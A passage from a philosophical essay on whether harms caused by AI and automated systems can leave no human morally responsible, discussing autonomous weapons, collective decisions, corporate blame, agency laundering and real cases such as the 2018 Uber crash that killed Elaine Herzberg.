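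The commander is the most natural person to blame. Sparrow considers the view that she accepts the risk when she sends the weapon out, just as an officer who orders an artillery strike accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. He replies that this is a peculiar way to treat "smart" weapons, which armies want because they are supposed to be more reliable than artillery. He also thinks that autonomy must be more than unpredictability. In his view, an autonomous weapon "could" choose the wrong target in some further sense, though he admits that this sense is somewhat mysterious.

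This is the weakest part of his argument. Johannes Himmelreich points out that it assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he rejects the assumption because a commander can decide not to deploy the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks that the military chain of command provides a way to work out who is responsible. Suppose trials show that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in 500, and a commander sends it against an army that is about to give up when she could have sent a human pilot. If it bombs the soldiers as they surrender, she is to blame, whether the machine acted for reasons or malfunctioned.

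However, the commander can control whether the aircraft is deployed without knowing what it will do. Suppose instead that it had spared everyone who surrendered in 10,000 realistic trials. She still controls whether it flies, but she has no more reason to expect a massacre than she would with a disciplined platoon. If it then kills prisoners for a reason nobody had thought of, she does not seem to have done anything wrong. So Himmelreich's objection answers the claim about control, but whether anyone is to blame depends on what she or somebody else could have foreseen.

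*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the argument, on the grounds that it presupposes something incoherent. Sparrow seems to make the weapon enough of an agent to take blame away from humans but not enough of one to deserve any. He thinks child soldiers show how this is possible. In his view, they are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to deserve punishment, so nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. Few people would agree with that last claim. A warlord who hands a rifle to a ten-year-old is to blame for what the child does with it, because anyone can foresee what armed children may do.

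Sparrow imagines punishing the machine by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy, and that if it could, we would have to mourn it like a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The objection matters for whether such weapons are permissible, but not for whether they are autonomous on the responsibility-based definition.

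The definition also requires less than Sparrow's argument because it needs only one possible case of harm for which no human is responsible. Sparrow objects to weapons that typically kill without anyone being responsible, and he accepts that war involves some accidents for which nobody could justly be held responsible. Someone who thinks the commander is nearly always to blame can therefore reject Sparrow's conclusion about war and still agree that the aircraft could cause one death for which no human is responsible.

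### Volunteering to take the blame

Someone could also close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever military robots do. Similarly, some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause, according to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*.

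Such promises can settle who will pay or resign, but they can't make blame fitting where it wasn't before. If a mother tells the police to blame her for her adult son's burglary, she doesn't become responsible for it. A general who promises to take the blame for what the robots do may acquire a duty to check them more carefully, and we could blame him for neglecting that duty. But if he carries it out perfectly and something unforeseeable happens, he isn't to blame, even though he volunteered to be.

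*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) contrasts the view that commanders must accept in advance that they are liable to blame and punishment with the more modest view that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened. The second view is easier to believe, since anyone can take on a duty to explain, but it changes what we mean by responsibility.

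### Owing an answer without deserving blame

Several philosophers who deny the responsibility gap also change what "responsibility" means. Daniel Tigard thinks moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies without leaving a gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise trace the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

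Our practices of blame are flexible. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and they worry that people who blame an algorithm may overlook its developers. But the fact that people blame something doesn't show that the blame is fitting.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) makes the most developed argument against the gap, claiming that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. The model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He drove carefully, but drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people, so he owes the family an answer. He must explain what happened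 from his side and acknowledge his part in it, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

Kiener supports this by pointing out that it would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The argument draws on John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. For example, a father who planned to take his children to the beach today but couldn't now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't undo the accident, so answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

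In the AI version, Carol led the engineers who built a self-driving car's neural networks, and Dan operates the car. An anomaly in Carol's system and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings each make the car speed up, and either alone would have caused the fatal crash. Neither of them was careless. Kiener holds that both are fully answerable, because a second cause doesn't reduce what either person owes. If Carol's system had instead contained a dormant fault that would have caused the crash only if Dan's settings hadn't, only Dan would be answerable. With more contributors, more people owe an answer, and the difficulty is dealing with them all.

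This seems right about what the driver owes, but it doesn't show that somebody is always to blame. Kiener says the paper is about answerability, not blameworthiness, and the driver, Carol and Dan are all blameless. If these examples work, they show that many people may have to answer for a harm even though nobody is to blame for it. The responsibility-based definition concerns blame and praise, so Kiener's argument doesn't affect it.

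Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly argues that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the harms their systems cause, even if they are not to blame for them. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents didn't pour it, but we expect them to apologise and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they hadn't understood what it is to be a parent.

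Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It arises when the boundary between one person's agency and another's is unclear. Developers are entangled with their software because they chose its training data and goals and decided when it was ready, and because building it is part of their professional identity. Stronger entanglement gives them more reason to make amends. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a bank's software wrongly refusing a loan. It says the developers and the staff who run the software should apologise to the applicant and fix the error. If they can't explain how the software makes decisions, they should replace it.

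Entanglement is less helpful for deciding whether anyone is to blame. If it is unclear how far a developer's choices produced the harm, it may be just as unclear whether she is blameless. Goetze's argument works as long as she isn't clearly at fault, but the definition requires a case in which she is clearly blameless. The care home is a better example because the story specifies what everyone knew and did.

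Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that supposed gaps in individual responsibility are cases in which either many people each contributed something or an organisation may be responsible as a whole. But the lifting robot would be a counterexample even if one engineer had designed it alone and used it to help her father. If she took every reasonable care and the lawnmower still confused the robot, she would owe him an apology, but he would have no reason to blame her.

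### Fewer victims, or someone to blame

The philosopher Linda Eggert argued in 2023 that even if algorithms can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, the lack of blame is in itself less troubling than people think. Only punishment requires someone to be morally responsible. Victims can have a claim to compensation even when no one is, because a duty to compensate can rest on having caused the harm or benefited from it. A person hit by a driverless car usually had a right not to be harmed, so Eggert doesn't think the collision is just bad luck, like being struck by lightning.

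Eggert thinks the trade-off between reducing harm and doing justice to its victims is a harder problem. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and are to blame for 900 of those deaths, while driverless cars would kill 200 people a year and nobody would be to blame. Switching to driverless cars would save 800 lives a year. But most families bereaved by human drivers can see somebody apologise or go to prison, whereas the 200 families bereaved by driverless cars would get compensation and an explanation.

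She accepts that, all else being equal, a world in which people can put wrongs right is better than one in which they can't. But she says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that the duty to make amends has a firmer basis. She thinks preventing harm should be the ultimate concern, though how much weight justice to victims deserves may vary from case to case. She doesn't claim to have resolved the conflict, which is harder than a comparison of 200 deaths with 1,000 suggests, because some of the 200 people killed by driverless cars would have got home safely if humans had still been driving.

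## What if many people contributed, or a company did?

The lifting robot injured Tom in a way nobody could have foreseen. Software can also do harm that somebody worried about beforehand, if several people shared the decision to use it and each did their part acceptably.

Suppose a company has written a program that recommends drug doses to nurses, and three reviewers decide whether to release it. They vote on whether the training data are sound and on whether the tests were adequate. If a majority votes yes on each question, the company releases the program.

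| Reviewer | Are the data sound? | Were the tests adequate? | Should the company release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marek | Yes | No | No |
| Joan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the program is released even though two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't be. The tests covered too few patients with kidney disease, as Marek feared, and one such patient dies of an overdose.

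Suppose Priya, the obvious person to blame because only she wanted the release, studied the test results carefully and came to a conclusion that a competent reviewer could reach. Joan made the same mistake about the tests but opposed the release, and Marek was right about the tests. The manager who chose the voting rule could have asked the reviewers directly whether to release the program, but perhaps she had good reason to trust the rule, since it required reviewers to give their reasons and had worked well for years.

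If the reviewers had seen the tally, they would have realised that most of them opposed the release, and anyone who then kept quiet would share the blame. So suppose they answered separately and a computer announced only the result. The example needs many assumptions like this to make everyone innocent, which suggests that when a real company causes harm, somebody is usually to blame.

This voting pattern is not unusual. Three reviewers can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways, and 16 of these lead to a release. In 6 of the 16, two of the three reviewers think the company shouldn't release the program. Real reviewers probably agree more often than they would if they answered at random. If there is a third question and each reviewer says no to a different one, all three questions still pass even though every reviewer opposes the release.

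### Many hands and no hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He wrote that so many officials contribute to what a government does that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted by Braham and van Hees in *Voids or Fragmentation*). Helen Nissenbaum later made the problem the first of her four barriers to accountability in computing, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

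AI agents probably make it harder to assign responsibility, because one company may train the model, another build the agent, and a third supply the tools the agent uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act handles this division of work badly. The Act assigns duties by role, and the makers of the tools often fall outside its main categories, so nobody has a complete view of the risks.

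But failing to find a culprit, as after Wanda Holbrook's death, doesn't mean there was none. The philosopher Philip Pettit claims that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. This "problem of no hands" is closer to what the responsibility-based definition requires. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) thought that both Thompson and Pettit had given up on individual responsibility too quickly.

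### Responsibility voids

A responsibility void is an outcome that several people bring about but for which none of them is individually responsible. Whether the three reviewers produced one depends on what "responsible" means.

Braham and van Hees say a person is responsible for an outcome if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, she causally contributed to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A vote contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. The three reviewers cast four yes votes between them, and changing any one to a no would have stopped the release, so all three contributed. Each could also have voted no on both questions. If that was reasonable, all three are responsible and there is no void.

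Pettit would say that it was not reasonable, because Marek believed the data were sound and so would have had to lie. Braham and van Hees replied in 2011 that committee members may vote strategically, and that a void arises here only if morality forbids them to, which they call a normative void. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone has a justified but false belief that leads them to ignore a possibility. They think both kinds are rare or avoidable in committees.

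Pettit's argument is the stronger one when the committee is reviewing safety. The company asked Marek about the data to get accurate information, which a review is unlikely to provide if people routinely lie. He also had no particular reason to think his honest yes would be decisive. Blaming him for it seems unfair, unless he was so sure the program would kill someone that he should have done whatever it took to stop it.

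Braham and van Hees accept that responsibility voids are harder to dismiss outside committees. For example, two friends might agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to the station and the other to a café, and neither could have made missing each other less likely by choosing somewhere else. Similarly, two engineers who can't communicate might each have to choose between metric and imperial units for their half of a program. In practice, engineers can nearly always communicate, and if they don't bother to, they are to blame for that.

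Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a much stricter test. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In a secret ballot, no reviewer had such a strategy, since the other two could have voted yes on everything. So nobody is responsible under this test, although all three reviewers are responsible for the same vote under Braham and van Hees's definition.

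This stricter kind of responsibility, which Naumov and Tao call counterfactual, is a poor guide to blame. Suppose three managers vote unanimously to sell a car whose brakes they know will fail. None of them could have stopped the sale alone, so none is counterfactually responsible, but all three are to blame. The test can also pick out the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The uncle is counterfactually responsible, because driving on would have prevented the crash, and the lorry driver is not, because his lorry was too heavy to stop in time. Few people would blame the uncle for obeying the traffic light. A gap in this formal sense therefore shows that nobody had the power to prevent the harm alone, but people may still be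 to blame for it.

### The price of a rule without gaps

Naumov and Tao proved that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, a rule has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". Under such a rule, however the decision unfolds, at some point one person can force either result. Their example is a dean who can decide a matter herself or pass it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible, because she could have decided the other way, even though no committee member is ever individually responsible. The company could close its gap in the same way by letting its head of safety settle each release herself, but her judgement could then override everyone else's.

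Giving each reviewer a veto seems gentler, but it solves only part of the problem. If the program is released and kills someone, all three reviewers are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it. But if one of them vetoes a good program and a patient dies whom it would have saved, nobody is counterfactually responsible for that death, because no reviewer could have guaranteed the program's release. Naumov and Tao find the same asymmetry in the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the president and two officers to turn their keys, since all three are responsible for a launch but none is responsible for a failure to launch.

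Having people decide in turn sometimes closes the gap. If Priya votes first, then Marek, then Joan, and each sees the earlier votes, Joan is responsible for the release. The question about the tests is tied when her turn comes, so she could have stopped the program by voting no. If Marek and Joan swap places, only Marek is responsible. It seems arbitrary for the voting order to decide this, since neither of them wanted the program released. The gap returns if the first two reviewers vote yes on everything. Jiang and Naumov describe a case in which no order helps. A prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him, so if both refuse, neither could have saved him alone.

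Braham and van Hees proved a related result for decisions with three or more possible outcomes, using their own weaker test. A rule can avoid voids without a dictator, but then responsibility sometimes fragments, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Alice and Ben are theorists, and Ben and Charlie are men. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators. Fragmentation doesn't affect whether software is autonomous, as long as somebody is responsible for the injury.

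In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) consider groups of people and AI agents whose members influence one another in a loop. They proved that once the AI agents are independent enough of their supervisors, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four requirements together. The requirements are that only those who contributed to an outcome are responsible for it, nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict, somebody always has a significant share, and the shares add up to the whole. The conflict isn't surprising, because if nobody could predict much, shares limited by foresight won't add up to the whole. The last two requirements assume that every harm is somebody's fault, so people who think some harms are nobody's fault can accept the theorem and reject those requirements.

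Another way to close a gap is to merge the decision makers. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of the two lakes it can reach, and if two factories choose the same lake, the fish there die. The factories decide in turn. When each has a different owner, fish may die even though no owner could have guaranteed their survival. If one company owns the second and third factories, it can always ensure that all three factories use different lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Merging the first two factories instead leaves the gap open.

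In this example a company is responsible, but if its two factory managers never speak to each other, there may be no human who could have saved the fish.

### Can a company deserve blame?

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argues that some companies can be morally responsible. Social scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. If we can't explain their behaviour otherwise, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think they really are agents. On his view, an agent is fit to be responsible if it meets the knowledge and control conditions and can also judge what is right and wrong and act accordingly. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose decisions bind the rest of the firm.

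List also argues that a company's actions are not automatically its members' actions. Members are responsible for the parts they played in running the company, authorising its actions or designing its structure, but their combined responsibility may be less than the harm seems to call for. He takes from Pettit the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a similar case, in which individuals bore some responsibility, but too little for the harm done.

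If a company is sloppy from top to bottom, many people in it are sloppy, and each deserves some blame. Their blame may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant, but that isn't enough to meet the responsibility-based definition, which requires that no human be morally responsible.

The dosing program is a better case for List. The company's official view was that the data were sound and the tests adequate, but only Priya believed both. List points out that a group can even hold a view that none of its members shares, as this company would have if its reviewers had voted on three questions. If a doctor who was her company's only member had doubted the tests as Marek did and the data as Joan did, but released the program anyway, we would call her reckless, and the reviewers' company had both doubts on file.

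Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites as opponents, deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible. One worry is that a company responds to moral reasons only because its staff do. List answers that it doesn't matter how a company manages to respond, as long as it does. But Véliz's argument about moral zombies would rule out moral responsibility for companies too, because a company can't feel guilt even if all its staff do.

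A simpler objection is that a human would have had to do what the company supposedly should have done, which was to count the votes another way or show somebody the tally. If nobody there could reasonably have been expected to think of that, it is odd to insist that the company should have. List could reply that we expect an organisation to combine what its members know separately, and that this is a large part of why we have organisations. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a company that fails to do this deserves blame or is just badly designed.

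List extends his argument to AI. He thinks of companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, and he sees no reason in principle why software couldn't meet the same three conditions. He did not claim in 2021 that any existing system met them. He adds that wanting to avoid a responsibility gap isn't evidence that something is responsible.

### "No human" or "no person"

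If companies can deserve blame, it matters whether we define autonomous software by harm for which no *human* is responsible or by harm for which no *person* is responsible. "Person" here includes any company or machine that can deserve blame.

| Who is to blame for the harm? | Is no human responsible? | Is no person responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careless reviewer | No | No |
| Only the company | Yes | No |
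| Only the software | Yes | No |
| Nobody | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the company is to blame for the overdose but none of its staff are, and a human or a company would be to blame for any other harm the dosing program could do. The program is then autonomous under the "no human" wording but not under the "no person" wording. Anyone who agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä can ignore this difference, because on their view no case belongs in the second or third row.

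Both wordings have an awkward consequence. With "no human", a company can make its software autonomous by dividing a decision among so many people that none of them is to blame. The doctor with her own firm would be to blame for releasing the program, so the overdose wouldn't count towards its autonomy, but the same overdose would count if her doubts had been divided among three reviewers. With "no person", if a robot that was a full moral agent freely chose to murder someone, the murder would not count towards its autonomy because the robot is itself a person and would be responsible, which is surely backwards. "No person other than the software itself" would avoid the second problem, but whoever applies it still has to decide whether companies can deserve blame.

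### Agency laundering

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how little anyone was responsible. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use "agency laundering" for a way of hiding responsibility that someone still has. An organisation, or a person, launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some matter;
2. it gives a process, a person or an algorithm a causal role in that matter;
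3. it presents this process, person or algorithm as neutral, reliable or the like;
4. it thereby obscures its own causal role;
5. as a result, it fails to account properly for what it is responsible for.

This kind of laundering doesn't require a computer. In one of their examples, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid a row, he appoints a committee that he knows will abolish it, then tells the subject's supporters that it was the committee's decision. If he had appointed the committee because he believes in running departments democratically, he would not be laundering anything, even if he could predict the result.

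The three reviewers could be part of a similar scheme. Suppose a manager wants to release the dosing program and has heard over lunch what each reviewer thinks. She knows a straight vote would fail, so she has them vote question by question. When the patient dies, she says the reviewers followed the procedure. The votes are the same as before, but now a human is to blame for the death.

Houston's school district used software that scored teachers by their students' test results, and it got rid of teachers with poor scores. It defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it, and Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district was laundering its responsibility for the dismissals. In Wisconsin, a judge consulted a program's estimate of the risk posed by a defendant, Eric Loomis, before sentencing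 him. The state's supreme court allowed this but required judges to have independent reasons for their sentences. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, because the judge still has to explain the sentence.

In agency laundering, unlike in a true gap, somebody is responsible and makes it hard for others to demand an explanation. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true gaps exist, but point out that claiming one can be a way of laundering agency. They use Matthias's example of a robot toy that runs into a child, and suppose the manufacturer never properly tested whether the toy could knock a toddler over. If the manufacturer then says machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have predicted the accident, it is using the supposed gap to hide its failure to test the toy properly.

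A company can deflect blame onto a person as well as onto an algorithm. A carmaker might put a safety driver in a car that gives her too little time to react, and then blame her for a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs blame that belongs elsewhere, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

Laundered harm doesn't make software autonomous, since a human, or at least a company, is responsible for it. But from outside it can look like a responsibility gap. Someone who saw only the dosing program's code and the reviewers' votes couldn't tell the scheming manager from the innocent one. They would also need to know what the manager had heard about the reviewers' opinions before choosing the voting rule.

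## Does the definition sort real and imagined cases correctly?

The responsibility-based definition seems to cover both too much and too little. It appears to count a thermostat as autonomous and to leave out a drone that hunts a man for weeks by itself. Changes to the definition can fix most of these cases, but each change has a drawback.

### A thermostat with a hidden flaw

A home thermostat turns the boiler on when the room falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 20. One winter night it leaves the boiler off because of a flaw that nobody could have found, and an old man dies of cold. No human is to blame, so the thermostat's program seems to be autonomous under the definition, which is absurd.

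Such a flaw is less likely than it sounds. If the thermostat reads temperatures from −40 to 60 degrees in tenths of a degree, it has 1,001 possible readings. The boiler is either on or off, so there are only 2,002 possible situations, and a computer can check all of them in under a second. A manufacturer that skips this check is to blame for any mistake in the rules. If nobody could have found the flaw, it was probably in the chip or the sensor. In that case the machine failed to carry out the algorithm, so it is fair to deny that the algorithm caused the death.

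But a thermostat can also do harm when every part of it works. Suppose it correctly turns on a boiler with a crack that no inspection would have found, and carbon monoxide kills the family. The thermostat's program helped cause the deaths, and nobody is to blame for them.

A better repair is to count a harm only if the way the algorithm chooses its outputs is the reason nobody is responsible. We can check this by imagining a sensible person doing the program's job by hand. A father who switched on the cracked boiler himself would have poisoned his family just as innocently, so these deaths don't count. The injury to Tom, the care home resident, does count, because a sensible nurse would not have wrenched his shoulders when a lawnmower started outside.

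The main problem with this repair is that the answer can depend on which person we imagine. One example is the dosing program that a company released after a muddled vote. A nurse reading doses off a printed table would have given the same overdose if the reviewers had approved the table in the same way. A doctor working out the dose might have avoided the overdose by considering the patient's kidneys. Some jobs, such as placing thousands of trades a second, are impossible for anyone to do by hand.

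The repair also makes the definition less purely functional than intended, because it now depends partly on how software chooses what to do and not just on what it can bring about. That seems worth accepting, since otherwise every switch connected to a faulty boiler would count as autonomous.

### Every program, given enough bad luck

The word "can" creates a separate problem, because any program that people use could contribute to a freak accident. For example, a calendar reminder might chime and cause a man on a ladder to look round and fall. Imagining a person in the program's place resolves this case, because a friend calling out the time might have startled him too, but it doesn't resolve every freak accident.

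Suppose a spam filter puts a message from a transplant clinic in the junk folder because the clinic's new address looks like one that fraudsters use. The clinic also rings the patient, but her phone has just broken, and she dies after missing the operation. A secretary sorting the mail would have noticed the message. If the filter's makers tested it well and it almost never makes such mistakes, probably nobody is to blame, and the filter counts as autonomous under the definition.

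The obvious repair is to require that harm of this kind be more than a remote possibility. Risk per use is a better measure of that than injuries per year, because a yearly count would make a program more autonomous whenever it was used more. Suppose the filter handles a billion messages a day and causes one such injury per 100 billion messages, while a care home's robot lifts people 20,000 times a year and causes one per million lifts. The filter injures somebody about every 100 days and the robot about every 50 years, but each lift is 100,000 times as risky as each message.

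Any particular threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, as it is for poisons, since almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose. A more awkward problem is that one convincing example is no longer enough to show that software is autonomous. Someone must also estimate how often unforeseen accidents happen. After ten million lifts, the robot's makers could count the injuries that nobody had foreseen. Before the first lift, when a care home most needs the estimate, they would have little evidence to base it on.

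### A murderer's drone

A man builds a drone to kill his business partner. It recharges from sunlight, recognises the partner's face, and chooses the time, place and method without contacting its owner. In the third week it kills the partner. By most standards the drone is extremely autonomous, but its owner is clearly to blame for the death.

The drone could still be autonomous because of some other harm, but it is hard to think of one. If the drone kills a stranger by mistake, its owner is also to blame, since he was wrong to release it. He might escape blame for a harm unrelated to what made the release wrong. Someone who hands a loaded pistol to a child is reckless because she might shoot somebody, and it is less clear that he is to blame if she drops it on her toe. Similarly, the drone's owner might not be to blame if its radio unforeseeably interfered with a neighbour's insulin pump.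 But that would be a poor reason to call the drone autonomous, because a radio on its own could cause the same harm.

So the definition seems to make a machine less autonomous the more wicked its owner is. If a mountain rescue team used the same drone to drop medicine to lost hikers, the drone could easily do harm that was nobody's fault.

We can fix this by defining software as autonomous if it could cause harm even if the people who built, ran and used it took reasonable care. The murderer's guilt then doesn't affect whether his drone counts as autonomous.

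No careful person would send out a drone to commit murder, so we have to change its task, but a different task is a different deployment. The most reasonable approach is to keep the machine, its surroundings and its freedom the same and change only the goal. This works for the drone, because finding a face and choosing a route are difficult whatever the purpose, but it works badly for a computer virus, which has no version with an innocent purpose to compare it with.

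### Before and after a risk is known

Learning of a fault can end a program's autonomy, as at the second care home, but the change looks stranger when the news comes from outside. Suppose a route planner sends a family across a causeway on Monday. An unusual wind brings the tide in an hour earlier than the tide tables predict, and the sea sweeps their car away. By Friday every newspaper has explained the danger. If the planner sends another family across in the same wind on Saturday, its makers are to blame.

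On the responsibility-based definition, whether software is autonomous depends partly on what people know. "Poisonous" doesn't work this way, since arsenic was poisonous before anybody knew it. But other useful words do. A murder stops being unsolved when somebody solves it, although the murder itself hasn't changed.

One alternative is to classify software permanently at its release. Then a company that ignored Friday's newspapers could keep calling its software autonomous, which would make the company look more innocent than it was. Another is to classify software by what anyone could have worked out with unlimited time, rather than by what people actually knew. But code and inputs determine what most programs do, so someone with unlimited time could predict nearly everything, and almost no software would be autonomous.

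It is better to attach a date and say that the route planner was autonomous on Monday. This is a nuisance for regulators, who could not certify a program just once, but they already revise the warnings on medicines as reports of side effects come in. Knowledge also spreads gradually. If the first warning about the causeway appears in a local sailing club's newsletter, a developer on another continent can hardly be blamed for missing it.

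### Elaine Herzberg and the car that kept changing its mind about her

An author can stipulate what everybody knew in an invented case, but somebody has to find it out in a real one. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), Chesterman asks who should answer for the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The possible answers are Uber, the safety driver, the company that made the AI, the car itself and no one. Chesterman adds that most people find the last answer wrong.

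The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes, established what happened but does not assign blame. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road at about ten at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software classified her.

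| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
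| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crossing. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or heading along a lane.

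With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the driver during that second. By then even the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

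The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

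The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). But a camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. If Vasquez's account had been the only evidence, the death might have passed for an accident that was no one's fault.

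Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee, but prosecutors had already declined to charge the company.

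Vasquez's plea doesn't show that she deserves all or even most of the blame. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of relying on automation. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. Vasquez and the people who ran Uber's tests can share the blame and all still be morally responsible.

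Intervention-based definitions disagree about the car. It had driven itself for 19 minutes, so it was highly autonomous by a simple count of interventions. But Chesterman says it was in theory a level 2 vehicle on the SAE scale, whose driver must watch the road, and that Vasquez behaved as if it were level 3. Under a property-based definition, whether the car was autonomous depends on which property the definition requires. The software could adjust its path to the traffic but could not set itself a new goal.

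Herzberg's death doesn't make the car autonomous under the responsibility-based definition, because people were to blame. Other harms that would make it autonomous are hard to find, because the software had such obvious gaps that whoever put it on a public road would be at fault for most crashes it could cause. If a child had run out from behind a van too late for the car to stop, the collision wouldn't count either, because a careful human driver would also have hit her.

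Imagining that everyone had taken reasonable care is less helpful here than it was for the drone. Careful designers would have written different software, which allowed for people who cross the road outside crosswalks. Their car might well be autonomous, but that doesn't tell us much about the car that killed Herzberg. The repair works when someone misuses a well-designed program, but not when the program itself is the result of carelessness.

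### Wanda Holbrook and the "rogue robot"

Wanda Holbrook's widower sued over her death at a Michigan car-parts factory. IBTimes UK covered the lawsuit under the headline *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory*. According to the lawsuit, Courthouse News reported, a robot "took Wanda by surprise". Both descriptions suggest that the machine behaved unpredictably.

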